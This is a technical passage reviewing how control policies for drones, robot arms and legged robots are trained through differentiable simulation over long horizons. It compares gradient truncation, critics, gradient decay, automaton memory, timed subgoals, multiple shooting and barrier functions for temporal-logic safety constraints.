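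A baseline can also sustain a mediocre performance. The paper shows Grad's success rates in charts but doesn't state them in the text, though it does give an upper limit. At 100 steps, the best baseline in this environment, a reinforcement learning method, succeeded 84% of the time averaged over ten tasks, so Grad's average was at most 84%. These figures also favour the baselines, because Meng and colleagues gave each one ten attempts from every starting state and counted only the best.

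The cross-entropy method also did as well at 1,000 steps as at 100. It tries many random variations of the policy's parameters and averages the best of them, without using gradients, so the longer tasks were probably not much harder to optimise. Grad's result therefore shows that a 1,000-step gradient can remain usable when the objective itself stays manageable.

With other machines, Grad's results varied greatly at horizons of only 100 or 200 steps:

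- **Robot arm, 100 steps:** Grad was a strong baseline. The policy sets the speed of each of the seven joints, so the physics is as simple as for the point in the plane.
- **Quadrotor, 100 steps:** its success rate fell by a large margin. The policy sets the force of each of the four motors.
- **Ant, 200 steps:** it did not work at all. Here the policy chooses waypoints, and a walking controller trained beforehand moves the legs.

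Meng and colleagues' method succeeded 86% of the time on the quadrotor and 62% on the Ant, while most baselines succeeded less than 10% of the time on these tasks. Meng and colleagues attribute Grad's failure on the Ant to a mismatch between the simulator's approximate gradients and motion that isn't truly differentiable. Exploding gradients could also be the cause, given what Metz and colleagues measured on the same kind of robot, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

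### Why the results disagree

For the point in the plane and the robot arm, the next position is the current position plus the commanded velocity times the time step. With the commands held fixed, a deviation stays exactly the same size, so $\partial f/\partial s$ is the identity matrix and the closed-loop Jacobian is

$$J_t = I + \Delta t\,\frac{\partial \pi_\theta}{\partial s}$$

where $\Delta t$ is the length of a step. Any growth has to come from the policy. If the policy steers back towards its route after a deviation, the deviation shrinks and the product cannot explode at any horizon. If its output has reached the speed limit, it hardly reacts at all, and $J_t$ is close to the identity.

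Small errors in a quadrotor's motion grow large even before the policy reacts. If a slightly wrong motor command leaves a level, hovering quadrotor rotating at 0.01 radians per second, then after ten seconds without correction it has tilted by about 6 degrees and drifted about 16 metres sideways. By contrast, a velocity error of 0.01 m/s that lasts for one 0.2-second step moves the point in the plane by 2 millimetres, however long the rollout continues. The quadrotor's drift grows with the cube of time, which is slower than exponential growth. But its policy has to react strongly to keep it level, and before training those reactions are as likely to increase the error as to reduce it.

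This explains why Grad did worse on the quadrotor, but not why it succeeded at 1,000 steps while plain gradient ascent failed on Hashemi and colleagues' car. The policy sets the car's velocity directly, so the car has the same $\partial f/\partial s$ as the point in the plane. The difference in results must come from the policies, the tasks or the training.

One likely reason is that the car's course grew with its horizon. The car had to move in roughly the right direction for the same share of the steps, which takes ten times as many commands at 1,000 steps as at 100. If the scene in *TGPO* stayed the same size, the point could still reach each region with a few dozen well-chosen commands just before the time window closed. The gradient for those commands would pass through only a few dozen Jacobians, even in a rollout of 1,000 steps. Both policies also receive the step number as an input,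 so training can change their behaviour late in the rollout without changing their early behaviour much.

The amount of training data may have mattered too. Meng and colleagues trained in 512 parallel environments and repeated every experiment with seven random seeds, whereas the car had one starting position and one set of weights for its long rollouts.

### Where the 100-step figure comes from

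Bozkurt and colleagues chose linear temporal logic for their tasks, a language related to STL that describes the order of events without exact deadlines. In explaining why they didn't use STL, they write that with backpropagation through time "gradients quickly deteriorate and become unreliable beyond roughly 100 time steps". They add that in random environments the method becomes ineffective over even a few steps.

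The paper cites no source for either statement and reports no experiment that tests them. Its training differentiated only through short stretches, so it doesn't show how a full backward pass would have performed. The statement about random environments is too strong as a general rule, because pathwise gradients succeeded in most runs on one version of the noisy 30-step cart-and-pole task of Parmas and colleagues.

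The growth rate of deviations predicts the limit better than a fixed number of steps does. Suppose we call a gradient unreliable once the product of Jacobians has grown a thousandfold. That takes 73 steps if deviations grow by 10% per step, and almost 700 if they grow by 1%. In the simulated Lorenz system of Mikhaeil and colleagues, where errors doubled every 46 steps, it would take about 460. The 100-step figure is right for a loop in which deviations grow by about 7% per step. Deviations of the point in the plane would grow that fast if its policy added 0.35 m/s in the wrong direction for every metre it was off course.

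## What is gained and lost by cutting or weakening the backward pass?

*Truncation* stops the backward pass after a fixed number of steps, called the window. The pass then multiplies fewer Jacobians, so their product is less likely to explode. But an action whose benefit appears after the window gets no credit for it. For example, a policy may learn not to brake if braking loses energy now and prevents a collision only after the window ends. A critic at the end of the window can restore the missing credit if it predicts the future well. Gradient decay replaces the sudden cut with a gradual one, but it weakens the credit for distant effects.

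### Which terms disappear

Suppose we divide a 200-step flight into windows of 20 steps and block the backward pass between them. The drone still flies the whole route, because the cut affects only the derivatives. If the loss scores every state, only 2,100 of the gradient's 20,100 terms remain. The gradient counts the effect of each window's first command on the next 20 states, but it counts the effect of the last command on only one.

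The truncated gradient is biased because the same terms are missing from every flight, so averaging over more flights can't restore them. The size of the bias depends on the loop. When a state loses a tenth of its value at each step and then gains $\theta$, the exact derivative is 10, and the last 20 commands supply 8.8 of it. If the state instead grows by a tenth at each step, the exact derivative after 200 steps is about 1.9 billion, and the last 20 commands supply only 57. The truncated derivative still has the right sign here, so training could use it, but with many parameters the missing terms can also change the gradient's direction.

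Choosing the cuts at random can remove the bias, as Corentin Tallec and Yann Ollivier showed in 2017. If the backward pass has a 5% chance of stopping at each step, it crosses 50 steps about 8% of the time, and multiplying the terms that survive by 13 makes their average correct. But this also makes the surviving long products 13 times larger, so it doesn't help when those products explode.

### Braking too late

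Suppose the drone flies at 4 m/s towards a pillar 10 metres ahead. Without braking, it arrives after 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds. The loss adds 0.02 for each 1 m/s² of braking, and 1 for each metre that the drone is inside a half-metre safety zone around the pillar at step 50. Braking by 1 m/s² only at the first step leaves the drone 12 centimetres further from the pillar at step 50. This lowers the safety-zone penalty by 0.12 and raises the braking penalty by 0.02, so following the exact gradient makes the policy brake harder.

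With a 20-step window, the gradient includes the penalty for braking but not the later reduction in collision penalty, so the update wrongly makes the policy brake less. The collision enters the window only when the drone is 4 metres from the pillar. If the drone can brake by at most 1.5 m/s², it needs 5.3 metres to stop, so it would still hit the pillar at 2 m/s even if it braked fully from that point.

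The same parameters produce every command, so the policy may still learn to brake in time. Training it to brake at 4 metres can also make it brake at 6, because the network's inputs are similar at both distances. But the truncated gradient doesn't ensure this, and the penalty for early braking discourages it.

### A narrow band of useful windows

Metz and colleagues showed the trade-off on their simulated Ant. They ran the robot for 400 steps, blocked the gradient at regular intervals, and varied the interval. With short intervals, the Ant typically learned to lunge a short distance to the right and stay on its feet. Training always failed with long intervals, and it also failed with the full 400-step gradient despite an extensive search for better settings. Only a narrow range of intermediate intervals produced a walking gait.

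A lunge produces its reward almost at once, so even a short window gives it full credit. Walking requires each step to leave the robot ready for the next one, and that benefit comes later. Truncation can work on a task like walking only if the benefit appears before the gradient becomes too noisy to use, which is not guaranteed.

### A critic at the end of the window

Xu, Makoviychuk and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation*, introduced short-horizon actor-critic (SHAC), which puts a critic at the cut. For a window of $h$ steps, the policy maximises

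$$\sum_{t=0}^{h-1} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t) + \gamma^h V(s_h)$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ the discount and $V$ the critic's prediction of all later rewards. In the backward pass, the slope of $V$ at $s_h$ replaces everything after the window. In the braking example, a good critic gives a low value to states in which the drone is fast and close to the pillar. Braking raises that value, so the gradient favours braking again. Each window starts where the previous one ended, so training still covers the whole task.

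The tasks used to test SHAC lasted up to 1,000 steps, and a window of 32 steps worked well on all of them. The largest gain came on a model of the human lower body with 152 muscles. There, SHAC matched PPO's reward in about 35 minutes, more than 17 times faster than PPO. After an hour and a half, it had twice the reward of the best policy that PPO or SAC found.

Without the critic, the method failed to learn a reasonable policy on the four main tasks. On the Ant, Xu and colleagues compared six window lengths from 4 to 128 steps and got the best rewards with 16 and 32. They kept the number of samples per update constant, so longer windows also meant fewer robots running in parallel, which may explain part of the drop in reward beyond 32 steps.

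The policy's update uses the critic's slope, but the critic is trained to fit values, so its slope can be wrong even when its values are accurate. For instance, an error of $0.01\sin(100x)$ changes the prediction by at most 0.01 but changes the slope by up to 1.

### Adapting the window to contact

Georgiev, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Horizon Actor-Critic for Policy Learning in Contact-Rich Differentiable Simulation*, looked for a better place to cut. For a window of $H$ steps, they bound the difference between the pathwise and likelihood-ratio estimates by

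$$H\, B_r B_\pi \left(\tfrac12 + B_f^{\,H-1}\right)$$

where $B_r$, $B_\pi$ and $B_f$ limit the slopes of the reward, the policy and the dynamics. Stiff contact makes $B_f$ large, and every extra step in the window multiplies its effect.

The first version of adaptive-horizon actor-critic (AHAC) ends the window when the derivative of the dynamics exceeds a threshold, so the backward pass never crosses a stiff contact. It earned more reward than SHAC on a one-legged hopper when training used a single simulation. But training normally runs many robots in parallel, and they touch the ground at different moments. Cutting each robot's gradient at its own contacts brought no improvement, probably because the unequal windows added variance.

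The parallel version therefore learns one window length for all the robots, based on how far their contacts exceed the threshold. Across five locomotion tasks, its reward was 40% higher than PPO's. On the Ant, the window settled at 29 steps, close to the length of a stride. SHAC did better with its window fixed at 29 steps than at the usual 32. Adapting the window during training worked better still, so the best length may change as the policy learns.

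### When a critic makes things worse

Deng tested windows of 10, 25 and 50 steps on a simpler task, in which a point has 100 steps to reach a goal while avoiding two round obstacles. One set of runs used a critic at each cut. The other used the sum of the rewards collected after the cut, treated as a constant. A constant has zero gradient, so those runs are equivalent to plain truncation.

| Window | Plain truncation: return | Success | Critic: return | Success |
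|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −22.3 | 90% | −61.7 | 0% |
| 25 | −15.1 | 100% | −34.5 | 50% |
| 50 | −10.5 | 100% | −9.8 | 100% |

Deng attributes the critic's failure to noisy predictions early in training and recommends the fixed totals for short windows. However, each row compares only one run per method. In a separate test with three random seeds, the critic reached 100% success with 25-step windows, so luck could account for much of the difference.

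The task also suits plain truncation unusually well. The reward at every step rises as the point gets closer to the goal, so a good move increases the reward within a few steps. The robots that Xu and colleagues trained can earn reward by lurching forward and then fall over after the window has ended, which may be why training them required a critic.

### Gradient decay

Gradient decay weakens the backward pass a little at every step instead of stopping it. Before each step, the program replaces the state $s_t$ that enters the simulator with

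$$\gamma s_t + (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{sg}(s_t)$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ (for "stop gradient") returns its input unchanged but has a derivative of zero. The two parts add up to $s_t$, so the simulation is the same as before. The derivative from one state to the next is multiplied by $\gamma$, and credit that crosses $k$ such links is multiplied by $\gamma^k$. This $\gamma$ differs from the discount, which reduces the weight of a late reward equally for every command that affected it.

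Azad and colleagues used decay for flights through clutter. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based End-to-End Learning for UAV Traversal of Irregular Gaps*, used it to train a drone to fly through narrow, tilted openings. They multiply each derivative by $e^{-\alpha \Delta t}$, which fixes the decay per second, so changing the time step doesn't change how far back in time credit reaches.

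Decaying the gradient can reverse an update, as truncation can. In the braking example, the saving of 0.12 passes back through 49 links between states. A decay factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ per link shrinks it to 0.075, which still outweighs the 0.02 cost of braking. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it shrinks to 0.0007, so the policy learns to brake less. The update changes sign at a $\gamma$ of about 0.964.

### Cutting the gradient through a policy's memory

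Many policies need memory because they can't observe everything that matters. Li, Huang and Duan (2026), in *When Does Backpropagating Through Policy Memory Matter?*, trained a quadrotor to follow a moving reference for 32 steps. In some cases the policy couldn't observe the quadrotor's velocity and had to estimate it from stored positions.

Credit can pass through this memory by two routes. *Representation credit* improves what the network writes into memory. *Closed-loop credit* passes from a stored observation to the physical state it measured, then to the commands that led to that state. The usual practice of cutting the backward pass at stored memory removes both. Li and colleagues gave each memory entry a duplicate with identical values that blocked one route or both. With the same parameters, all versions flew identically, so any difference after training came from the backward pass.

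When the policy observed its velocity exactly, none of the memory cuts changed the final tracking error by more than 0.3% on average. When velocity was hidden, the cuts mattered, and decay changed which one mattered:

| Credit removed, velocity hidden | Change in error, no decay | Change in error, $\gamma = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | +26% | +34% |
| Closed-loop | +15% | −1% |

Li and colleagues chose $\gamma = 0.8$ after analysing these 16 random seeds, so they wrote down a prediction before training with 16 new seeds. They predicted that decay would reduce the harm from removing closed-loop credit more than it reduced the harm from removing representation credit. This happened in 14 of the 16 new seeds.

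When the gradient was decayed with $\gamma = 0.8$, the final error of the policy with no memory cut was 1.6 to 1.9 times as high as without decay. With $\gamma = 0$, which keeps only the effect of each command on the next state, training stalled with an error at least 16 times as high. The exact gradient was evidently usable over 32 steps on this quadrotor, so weakening it discarded useful information.

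Cutting all gradients between steps does less harm when every step has its own target. *Neuroll* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on networks for fluid simulation in which doing this only slightly reduced accuracy. Longer rollouts improved those networks up to a point, after which the missing gradients made training worse.

The most harmful cut in the quadrotor experiments stopped gradients at every observation, including the current one. It raised the error in every seed, by 51% to 107% on average depending on how well the policy could observe its velocity. This cut removes the second part of the closed-loop Jacobian, the policy's reaction to a deviation. Ma and colleagues left out the same part without harm, so its importance depends on the task.

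Experiments on a cart-pole gave no clear comparison of the two routes. Near the upright position, a small tilt grows by a factor of 1.22 per step, or about 580 over 32 steps. Without decay, the error rose to at least twice its lowest value by the end of training in 23 of 64 runs. With a decay of $\gamma = 0.9$, which lowers the factor to 1.10 per step, the same happened in 12 of 64 runs.

The size of each route's gradient was a poor guide to the route's importance. When velocity was hidden, the closed-loop part of the gradient was more than twice as large as the representation part, yet removing the representation part did more damage in the original seeds. Li and colleagues recommend comparing short training runs instead.

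Cuts can even make a gradient less stable. In a model of ship motion over 288 steps, the versions without closed-loop credit produced 243 numerical overflows or invalid gradients, compared with 13 in the versions that kept it. Li and colleagues suspect that a partial cut removes terms that would have cancelled others. For example, if the physics multiplies a deviation by 1.1 and the policy's reaction subtracts 0.2, the closed-loop Jacobian is 0.9 and its product over many steps shrinks. If the cut removes the reaction, the Jacobian becomes 1.1 and the product explodes.

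### Updates that are not gradients

In *Stabilizing Backpropagation Through Time to Learn Complex Physics*, Schnell and Thuerey (2024) also block gradients at the policy's input, but to prevent explosions. They keep the full chain of derivatives through the physics because, they argue, conservation laws often stop it from growing or shrinking much.

The altered update isn't the gradient of any function. In a true gradient, the rate at which the first component changes with $\theta_2$ equals the rate at which the second changes with $\theta_1$. An altered backward pass can break this rule, and its updates can then go round in circles. Suppose the minimum is at $(0, 0)$ and the update is

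$$(-\theta_1 - 2\theta_2,\; -\theta_2 + 2\theta_1)$$

One part of the field points towards the minimum, and another part, twice as large, points around it. When Schnell and Thuerey followed this field with Adam, a standard optimiser that builds up momentum, Adam circled the minimum without converging.

The proposed remedy is to compute the ordinary gradient as well, keep each component of the altered update whose sign agrees with it, and set the others to zero. An exploding gradient then can't cause a huge update, because only its signs are used. In a chaotic rollout, though, those signs may be close to random.

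The method did best on the harder tasks. In a 128-step quantum control problem, the ordinary gradient varied in size by more than 35 orders of magnitude, while the altered update stayed about the same size because the physics conserves total probability. In another task, a cart had 100 steps to swing up one or more poles. Every method solved the one-pole version, but only the combined update solved the versions with three and four.

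On the quadrotor, by contrast, the cut raised error by 51% to 107%, probably because the 32-step gradient was already stable and the cut brought little benefit. The longer tasks had badly unbalanced gradients, and removing the policy's reactions from the gradient helped more than the lost information hurt.

The altered update is guaranteed to be zero only where the final state hits its target exactly and the loss is zero. A loss that balances safety against energy or time usually has a minimum above zero, and at that minimum the altered update can push the policy away from the best solution.

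Blocking a gradient can correct a flaw in the loss. Zhang, Hu and colleagues multiply a drone's position error by a weight that increases as the drone approaches an opening. If gradients passed through this weight, training could lower the loss by keeping the drone away from the opening. They treat the weight as a constant at each step, so training lowers the loss by making the drone fly more accurately. In their tests, this prevented hesitation and helped the drone pass through smoothly.

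### When the critical time lies beyond the window

Suppose the robustness of a 200-step flight depends on the clearance at step 190, and the truncation window is 32 steps. Under plain truncation, commands before step 158 receive no gradient from that clearance. If a wrong turn at step 100 made a collision unavoidable, training can't correct the turn directly, because the gradient there comes only from other terms, such as energy use.

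A critic can pass the information back one window at a time. It first learns that certain states around step 158 lead to a collision, then that certain states around step 126 lead to those. Errors in its predictions for later states carry over into its predictions for earlier ones. SHAC's critic predicts a sum of rewards, so it suits a penalty added up over steps better than the robustness of a whole flight, which requires a critic that tracks the constraint's progress. The first version of AHAC ends the window at a stiff contact. If that contact is the collision itself, the clearance just before impact stays inside the window, but the critic has to predict everything that follows.

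Decay preserves part of the credit. Over 190 steps, credit for the first command shrinks to 15% of its size with $\gamma = 0.99$, to 0.3% with 0.97, and to practically nothing with 0.8. This shrinkage can help in an unstable loop. If deviations grow by 3% per step, a $\gamma$ of 0.97 almost exactly cancels the growth. In a stable loop, the exact credit is already tiny, and decay shrinks it further, so any immediate cost will outweigh it.

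Schnell and Thuerey's altered backward pass reaches the first command, but it calculates that command's effect as if all later commands stayed fixed. Controller dropout does the same for most steps. By this calculation, adding 1 m/s² to the first command moves the drone in straight-line flight 47 centimetres by step 190. The real change under the policy that steers towards the pad is about a nanometre, because later commands correct the rest. The altered update is large enough to train on, but it greatly overstates the first command's effect.

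## Can the constraint be divided so that no gradient crosses the whole rollout?

Many constraints can be divided this way, but each method leaves another problem to solve. If the state includes a record of the past, training can differentiate through short stretches and use a critic to predict the rest, but those predictions must be accurate. Giving each subgoal a fixed time provides a nearby target, but requires a way to choose the times. Optimal control cuts a trajectory into segments and solves for them together, which suits a single trajectory better than a policy. A barrier function turns "always safe" into a condition on a single step, though finding such a function can be as hard as the original problem.

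### Remembering the worst moment

For "always avoid the pillar", all that a critic needs to know about the past is the smallest clearance so far. Let $h(s)$ be the clearance in state $s$ and $z_t$ this running minimum:

$$z_0 = h(s_0), \qquad z_{t+1} = \min(z_t,\, h(s_{t+1}))$$

At the end of the flight, $z_T$ is the robustness. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into an ordinary sum by rewarding only the changes in this record. Here is a flight of five steps:

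| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance (m) | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Smallest so far, $z_t$ | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Reward | 1.5 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rewards add up to 0.3, the smallest clearance. Nägele and colleagues prove that the sum of the rewards and the smallest clearance have the same average under any policy, so standard reinforcement learning applies. "Eventually" constraints can be handled the same way with a running maximum.

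The policy needs the extra number as well as the critic. In a two-step example from the same paper, the goal is to maximise the average of the smaller of two rewards, and the first reward is 1 or −1 at random. If the first reward is 1, a second-step gamble that pays 1 with 90% probability and −2 otherwise gives an average minimum of 0.7. If the first reward is −1, the same gamble gives −1.1, so any certain reward of at least −1 would be better. A policy that has no record of the first reward can't choose correctly.

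Adding $z_t$ to the state lets backpropagation stop early, but it doesn't shrink the gradient over the whole flight. The derivative of $z_{t+1}$ with respect to $z_t$ is 1 when the new step leaves the minimum unchanged and 0 when it lowers it, so backpropagating through every step still produces the same long product of Jacobians. If the window instead ends at step 3, the critic receives $z_3 = 0.3$ and predicts the smaller of 0.3 and the closest approach still to come. If the drone is expected to pass within 0.1 metres of the pillar later on, the critic's slope with respect to the drone's physical state pushes the drone away from the pillar. If the closest later approach is expected to be at least 0.5 metres, that slope is zero, because the later steps can't change the minimum.

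That zero slope also means that once the drone has hit the pillar with a margin of −0.1, it gets no gradient for avoiding a second, milder collision. Discounting causes another problem, because the rewards add up to the minimum only if they all count equally. With a discount of 0.99, a drop in clearance at step 100 counts only 37% as much as the same drop at the start, so a late collision is penalised less than an early one.

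Nägele and colleagues tested the method on a simulated spacecraft landing in random wind, with a penalty on its highest speed. The resulting policy balanced landing score and top speed better than one penalised for the sum of its squared speeds. Both policies were trained with PPO, so the experiment supports the new objective but doesn't test it with short pathwise gradients.

### An automaton that tracks progress

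If the drone must visit a checkpoint and then land, a running minimum is not enough. An *automaton*, which has a fixed set of states and moves between them when certain events happen, can keep the record instead. This task needs three states: nothing done, checkpoint visited, and both done. A fourth can record a collision.

An ordinary automaton jumps from one state to the next, which gives no useful derivative. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin therefore replace the automaton's current state with a list of probabilities, one for each state. At every step, a sigmoid turns the margin by which each condition is met or missed into a probability, and a matrix multiplication moves probability between the states. Suppose the list starts at (1, 0, 0) and the drone gets close enough to the checkpoint for the sigmoid to return 0.3. The list becomes (0.7, 0.3, 0), and after another step at the same distance it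 is (0.49, 0.51, 0). The reward depends on the probability in the accepting states, so it has a derivative with respect to the drone's position. The policy and the critic both receive the list as part of the state.

The drawback, as the example also shows, is that near misses accumulate. With lengths in centimetres and a standard sigmoid, a drone that hovers 2 centimetres short of the checkpoint has a 12% probability of moving on at each step. After ten steps, 72% of the probability has moved on, although the drone never reached the checkpoint. A steeper sigmoid reduces this error but gives a smaller gradient further from the checkpoint.

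In the main experiments, three robots with legs had to keep their bodies above a critical height, accelerate to a set speed and then stop, in rollouts of 1,024 steps. A cart-pole had to move the tip of its pole through two heights in order. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin trained with the short-window methods SHAC and AHAC. The score runs from 0 to 1 and approximates the probability of success.

- **Cart-pole:** both methods passed 0.8 within 20 million simulated steps. SAC learned nothing useful in 100 million steps in any of its five runs, and PPO failed in one.
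- **One-legged hopper:** both methods again passed 0.8 within 20 million steps, while PPO needed the full 100 million.
- **Running cheetah:** both methods passed 0.9. PPO and SAC ended with worse policies.

When the task required only one event, such as reaching a certain speed, all four algorithms scored above 0.9, so the more complex requirements probably held PPO and SAC back. But all four used the same automaton as memory, so the gap between them measures the value of the simulator's derivatives. The automaton made short windows possible.

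This kind of automaton can't express exact deadlines, so Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai use one with clocks. For the requirement "whenever the drone leaves the pad, it must return within a second", each departure can start a new clock, and the memory becomes a list of clock readings. The list can grow without limit, so they cap its length and count anything that doesn't fit as a failure. A policy that reaches the maximum score then satisfies the requirement with probability 1, but if the list is too short, there may be no policy that can reach that score. They trained with standard reinforcement learning, and their policies met the requirements more often than policies trained on robustness.

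### Choosing a time for each subgoal

The requirement "reach A and reach B, each within 160 steps" doesn't set the order of the visits or their exact times. Meng and colleagues argue that these missing times are the main reason STL tasks are hard for reinforcement learning. Their method, temporal grounded policy optimization (TGPO), supplies these times.

The upper level of TGPO chooses a schedule, for instance A at step 35 and B at step 120. It gives each "eventually" a specific time, and turns "stay above one metre until the pad is directly below" into a time for reaching the pad and a height limit that applies until then. The lower level is a policy that receives the schedule, the current step, and a record of completed subgoals and violated constraints. It earns a reward at every step for being closer to the current subgoal, a bonus for each subgoal it completes, and a penalty for violating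 a constraint.

With two events and 161 possible steps for each, there are about 26,000 schedules. During training, TGPO picks half of its schedules at random. It finds another 40% by a random walk that favours schedules to which the critic assigns a high value, and takes the last 10% from the best schedules so far. To run the trained policy, it selects the schedule with the highest predicted value and follows it.

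| Machine | Horizon | TGPO's success rate | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point in a plane | 100 | 87.5% | 84.1% for the best one |
| Point in a plane, simpler tasks | 50 to 1,000 | stayed high | reinforcement learning fell sharply |
| Quadrotor | 100 | 86.5% | mostly below 10% |
| Ant | 200 | 61.6% | mostly below 10% |

In the point-in-a-plane task, the best baseline adds the whole past trajectory to the state. This adds 200 numbers after 100 steps and 2,000 after 1,000, which may explain why the baseline's success rate fell.

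Tests with parts of the method removed suggest that the nearby target matters most. On the point in a plane, a reward based only on robustness gave a success rate of 12%. Adding the penalty for violations raised it to 47%, and adding the distance to the current subgoal raised it to 85%. The full mixture of schedules reached 89%, while purely random schedules gave 80%. Schedules chosen only by the critic gave 54%, probably because an untrained critic steered the search away from good schedules.

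TGPO trains its policy with PPO, so no gradient passes through the simulator. Timed subgoals should also help methods that do differentiate through it, since a command changes the distance to the current subgoal within a few steps, but these experiments don't test that. Meng and colleagues searched over at most five unknown times, and each new one multiplies the number of possible schedules. TGPO may also be inefficient for requirements that contain "or" or that need an event to recur forever.

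### Solving for separate segments

The direct methods described so far all use *single shooting*, in which an optimiser chooses the commands and a simulation determines all the states. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends it when the horizon is moderate and the rollout is not too sensitive to early changes.

*Multiple shooting* divides the rollout into segments and makes the state at the start of each one a free variable. Let $x_k$ be the starting state of segment $k$, $u_k$ its commands, and $\Phi$ the result of simulating it. The optimiser must then satisfy a continuity condition at every joint:

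$$x_{k+1} = \Phi(x_k, u_k)$$

At first the segments need not meet. The optimiser closes the gaps while it improves the objective.

Suppose a rollout has 1,000 steps and each enlarges a deviation by 10%. The derivative across the whole rollout is about $2.5 \times 10^{41}$. If we cut the rollout into 50 segments of 20 steps, the derivative across each segment is only $1.1^{20}$, or about 6.7. *Collocation* replaces the simulation with a smooth curve, usually made of polynomials. The optimisation variables are the states at many points along the curve, and the curve's slope must match the dynamics at chosen points. Each condition then involves only a short piece of the trajectory.

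The free states are especially useful for trajectory-level constraints. "Always avoid the pillar" becomes a separate inequality, $h(x_k) \ge 0$, for each free state, with further checks inside the segments. If step 190 is a joint, the clearance there depends directly on one of the variables, and its derivative contains no Jacobians. *Receding Horizon Curiosity* (2019) notes this advantage and reports that multiple shooting converges faster and is more numerically stable than single shooting. A designer can also start the optimiser from a rough path that already passes the pillar on the correct side.

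### Where the instability goes

The continuity conditions still link the 50 factors of 6.7, whose product is $2.5 \times 10^{41}$. Suppose the optimiser stops when every gap is smaller than a micrometre. Without correction, a one-micrometre gap grows to about 190 metres within ten segments. A list of commands can therefore satisfy every condition to high precision and still crash the drone.

The optimiser also has to solve a larger problem. If it closes one gap by moving the start of the next segment, the end of that segment can move up to 6.7 times as far and open a bigger gap. It therefore has to adjust all the segments and commands together, usually by solving a large system of linear equations at each iteration. When the commands can counteract deviations, this system may be easy to solve even though single shooting fails. When they can't, small rounding errors can produce large errors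 in the solution.

Condensing shrinks the system by using the linearised continuity conditions to eliminate the intermediate states. *A condensing approach to multiple shooting neural ordinary differential equation* (2025) applies it to networks that learn how a system changes over time. Condensing multiplies the segments' derivatives together again, so the large numbers return. But the simulations remain short, which still helps when a long simulation responds erratically to its starting state.

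*Per Astronomix ad Astra* compared single and multiple shooting on inferring the initial state of a turbulent mixing layer between two fluids from a later observation. Single shooting did better over the short horizon. When the horizon was three times as long, its optimiser got stuck, and multiple shooting recovered the initial state with about a tenth of the error. Multiple shooting's final loss was also a thousand times lower, but that figure is less meaningful because the segments did not yet join up. The experiment optimised one trajectory and had no policy.

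The optimisation problem is much larger for a policy than for a single flight. With 13 numbers per state, splitting one flight into 50 segments adds 49 intermediate states, or 637 variables. Training on 1,000 starting positions would add 637,000 variables. All 50,000 segments would share the same $\theta$, so one change to $\theta$ would alter them all and could reopen gaps in every flight. The optimiser would also have to find the intermediate states from scratch for each new starting position. Splitting the rollout does not make an unstable closed loop stable, because nothing resets the drone between segments when the trained policy flies.

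One way to avoid this problem is to optimise many trajectories separately and train a policy to imitate them. *Safe Model-based Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Liu, Nishioka and Belta, 2021) describes earlier work that did this for STL tasks, but notes that generating the examples takes a lot of computation.

### Safety one step at a time

A *control barrier function* replaces "always safe" with a test of each command. It is a function $b(s)$ that is zero or positive only in safe states. Liu and colleagues use this test, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

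$$b(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\, b(s_t)$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, a command may use up at most a tenth of the remaining margin. The proof that this keeps the whole trajectory safe is short:

1. Assume that $b(s_0) \ge 0$ and that every step passes the test.
2. If $b(s_t) \ge 0$, then $(1-\alpha)\,b(s_t) \ge 0$, so $b(s_{t+1}) \ge 0$ as well.
3. Repeating this from the first step gives $b(s_t) \ge (1-\alpha)^t\, b(s_0) \ge 0$ for every $t$, so every state is safe.

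The derivative of the test with respect to a command crosses one step, however long the flight is.

The hard part is to find a $b$ for which some permitted command always passes. Clearance alone usually fails. In the earlier braking example, the drone still had 4 metres of clearance when it could no longer avoid a collision. Subtracting the stopping distance gives a function that works for a drone flying straight at the pillar:

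$$b = d - \frac{v^2}{2 \times 1.5}$$

Here $d$ is the clearance, $v$ is the speed and 1.5 m/s² is the maximum deceleration. At 4 m/s, $b$ is 4.7 metres when the clearance is 10 metres and −1.3 metres when it is 4 metres. Full braking keeps $b$ constant, so a drone that starts with $b \ge 0$ always has a command that passes.

The formula works because the stopping distance already accounts for the next few seconds of flight. A more complex machine needs an equivalent derived from its dynamics and command limits. The value function for "always avoid" gives the best robustness still achievable from each state. The best command never lowers this value, so the function would serve as a barrier function wherever it is not negative. But computing it means solving the long-horizon problem for every state.

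Liu and colleagues didn't know the dynamics, so they trained two networks to model them. Before each command, they solved a small optimisation problem to find the smallest change to the policy's command that would pass the test, with an extra margin for the model's uncertainty. In simulation this greatly reduced the chance of reaching unsafe states. They say it improves safety but doesn't guarantee it, because the model can be biased and its error can exceed the margin. During training they also stopped the system whenever it came too close to an unsafe state.

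Their barrier functions covered only the safety part of each requirement. For the rest, they still maximised the robustness of the whole trajectory. A barrier for the pillar can't make the drone reach the pad, and it may keep the drone hovering in front of the pillar until the deadline passes. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai note that barrier methods for STL typically cover only part of the language, assume linearity or require also computing which states the system can reach.

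### A tube around an acceptable path

*Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2026) extends the step-by-step idea to complete STL requirements. The method starts with a *spatiotemporal tube*, a region that changes with time, such as a ball that moves around the pillar and reaches the pad before the deadline. The tube is valid if every trajectory that stays inside it satisfies the requirement. The policy then needs only its state and the time, because the tube's position at each moment already accounts for the order of events and the deadlines.

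Someone has to build the tube first, which means settling most of the questions that made the requirement difficult, such as which side of the pillar to pass. The definition of a valid tube also doesn't require that the machine can stay inside it, so a tube with a sharp corner may satisfy the logic but be impossible for a drone to follow.

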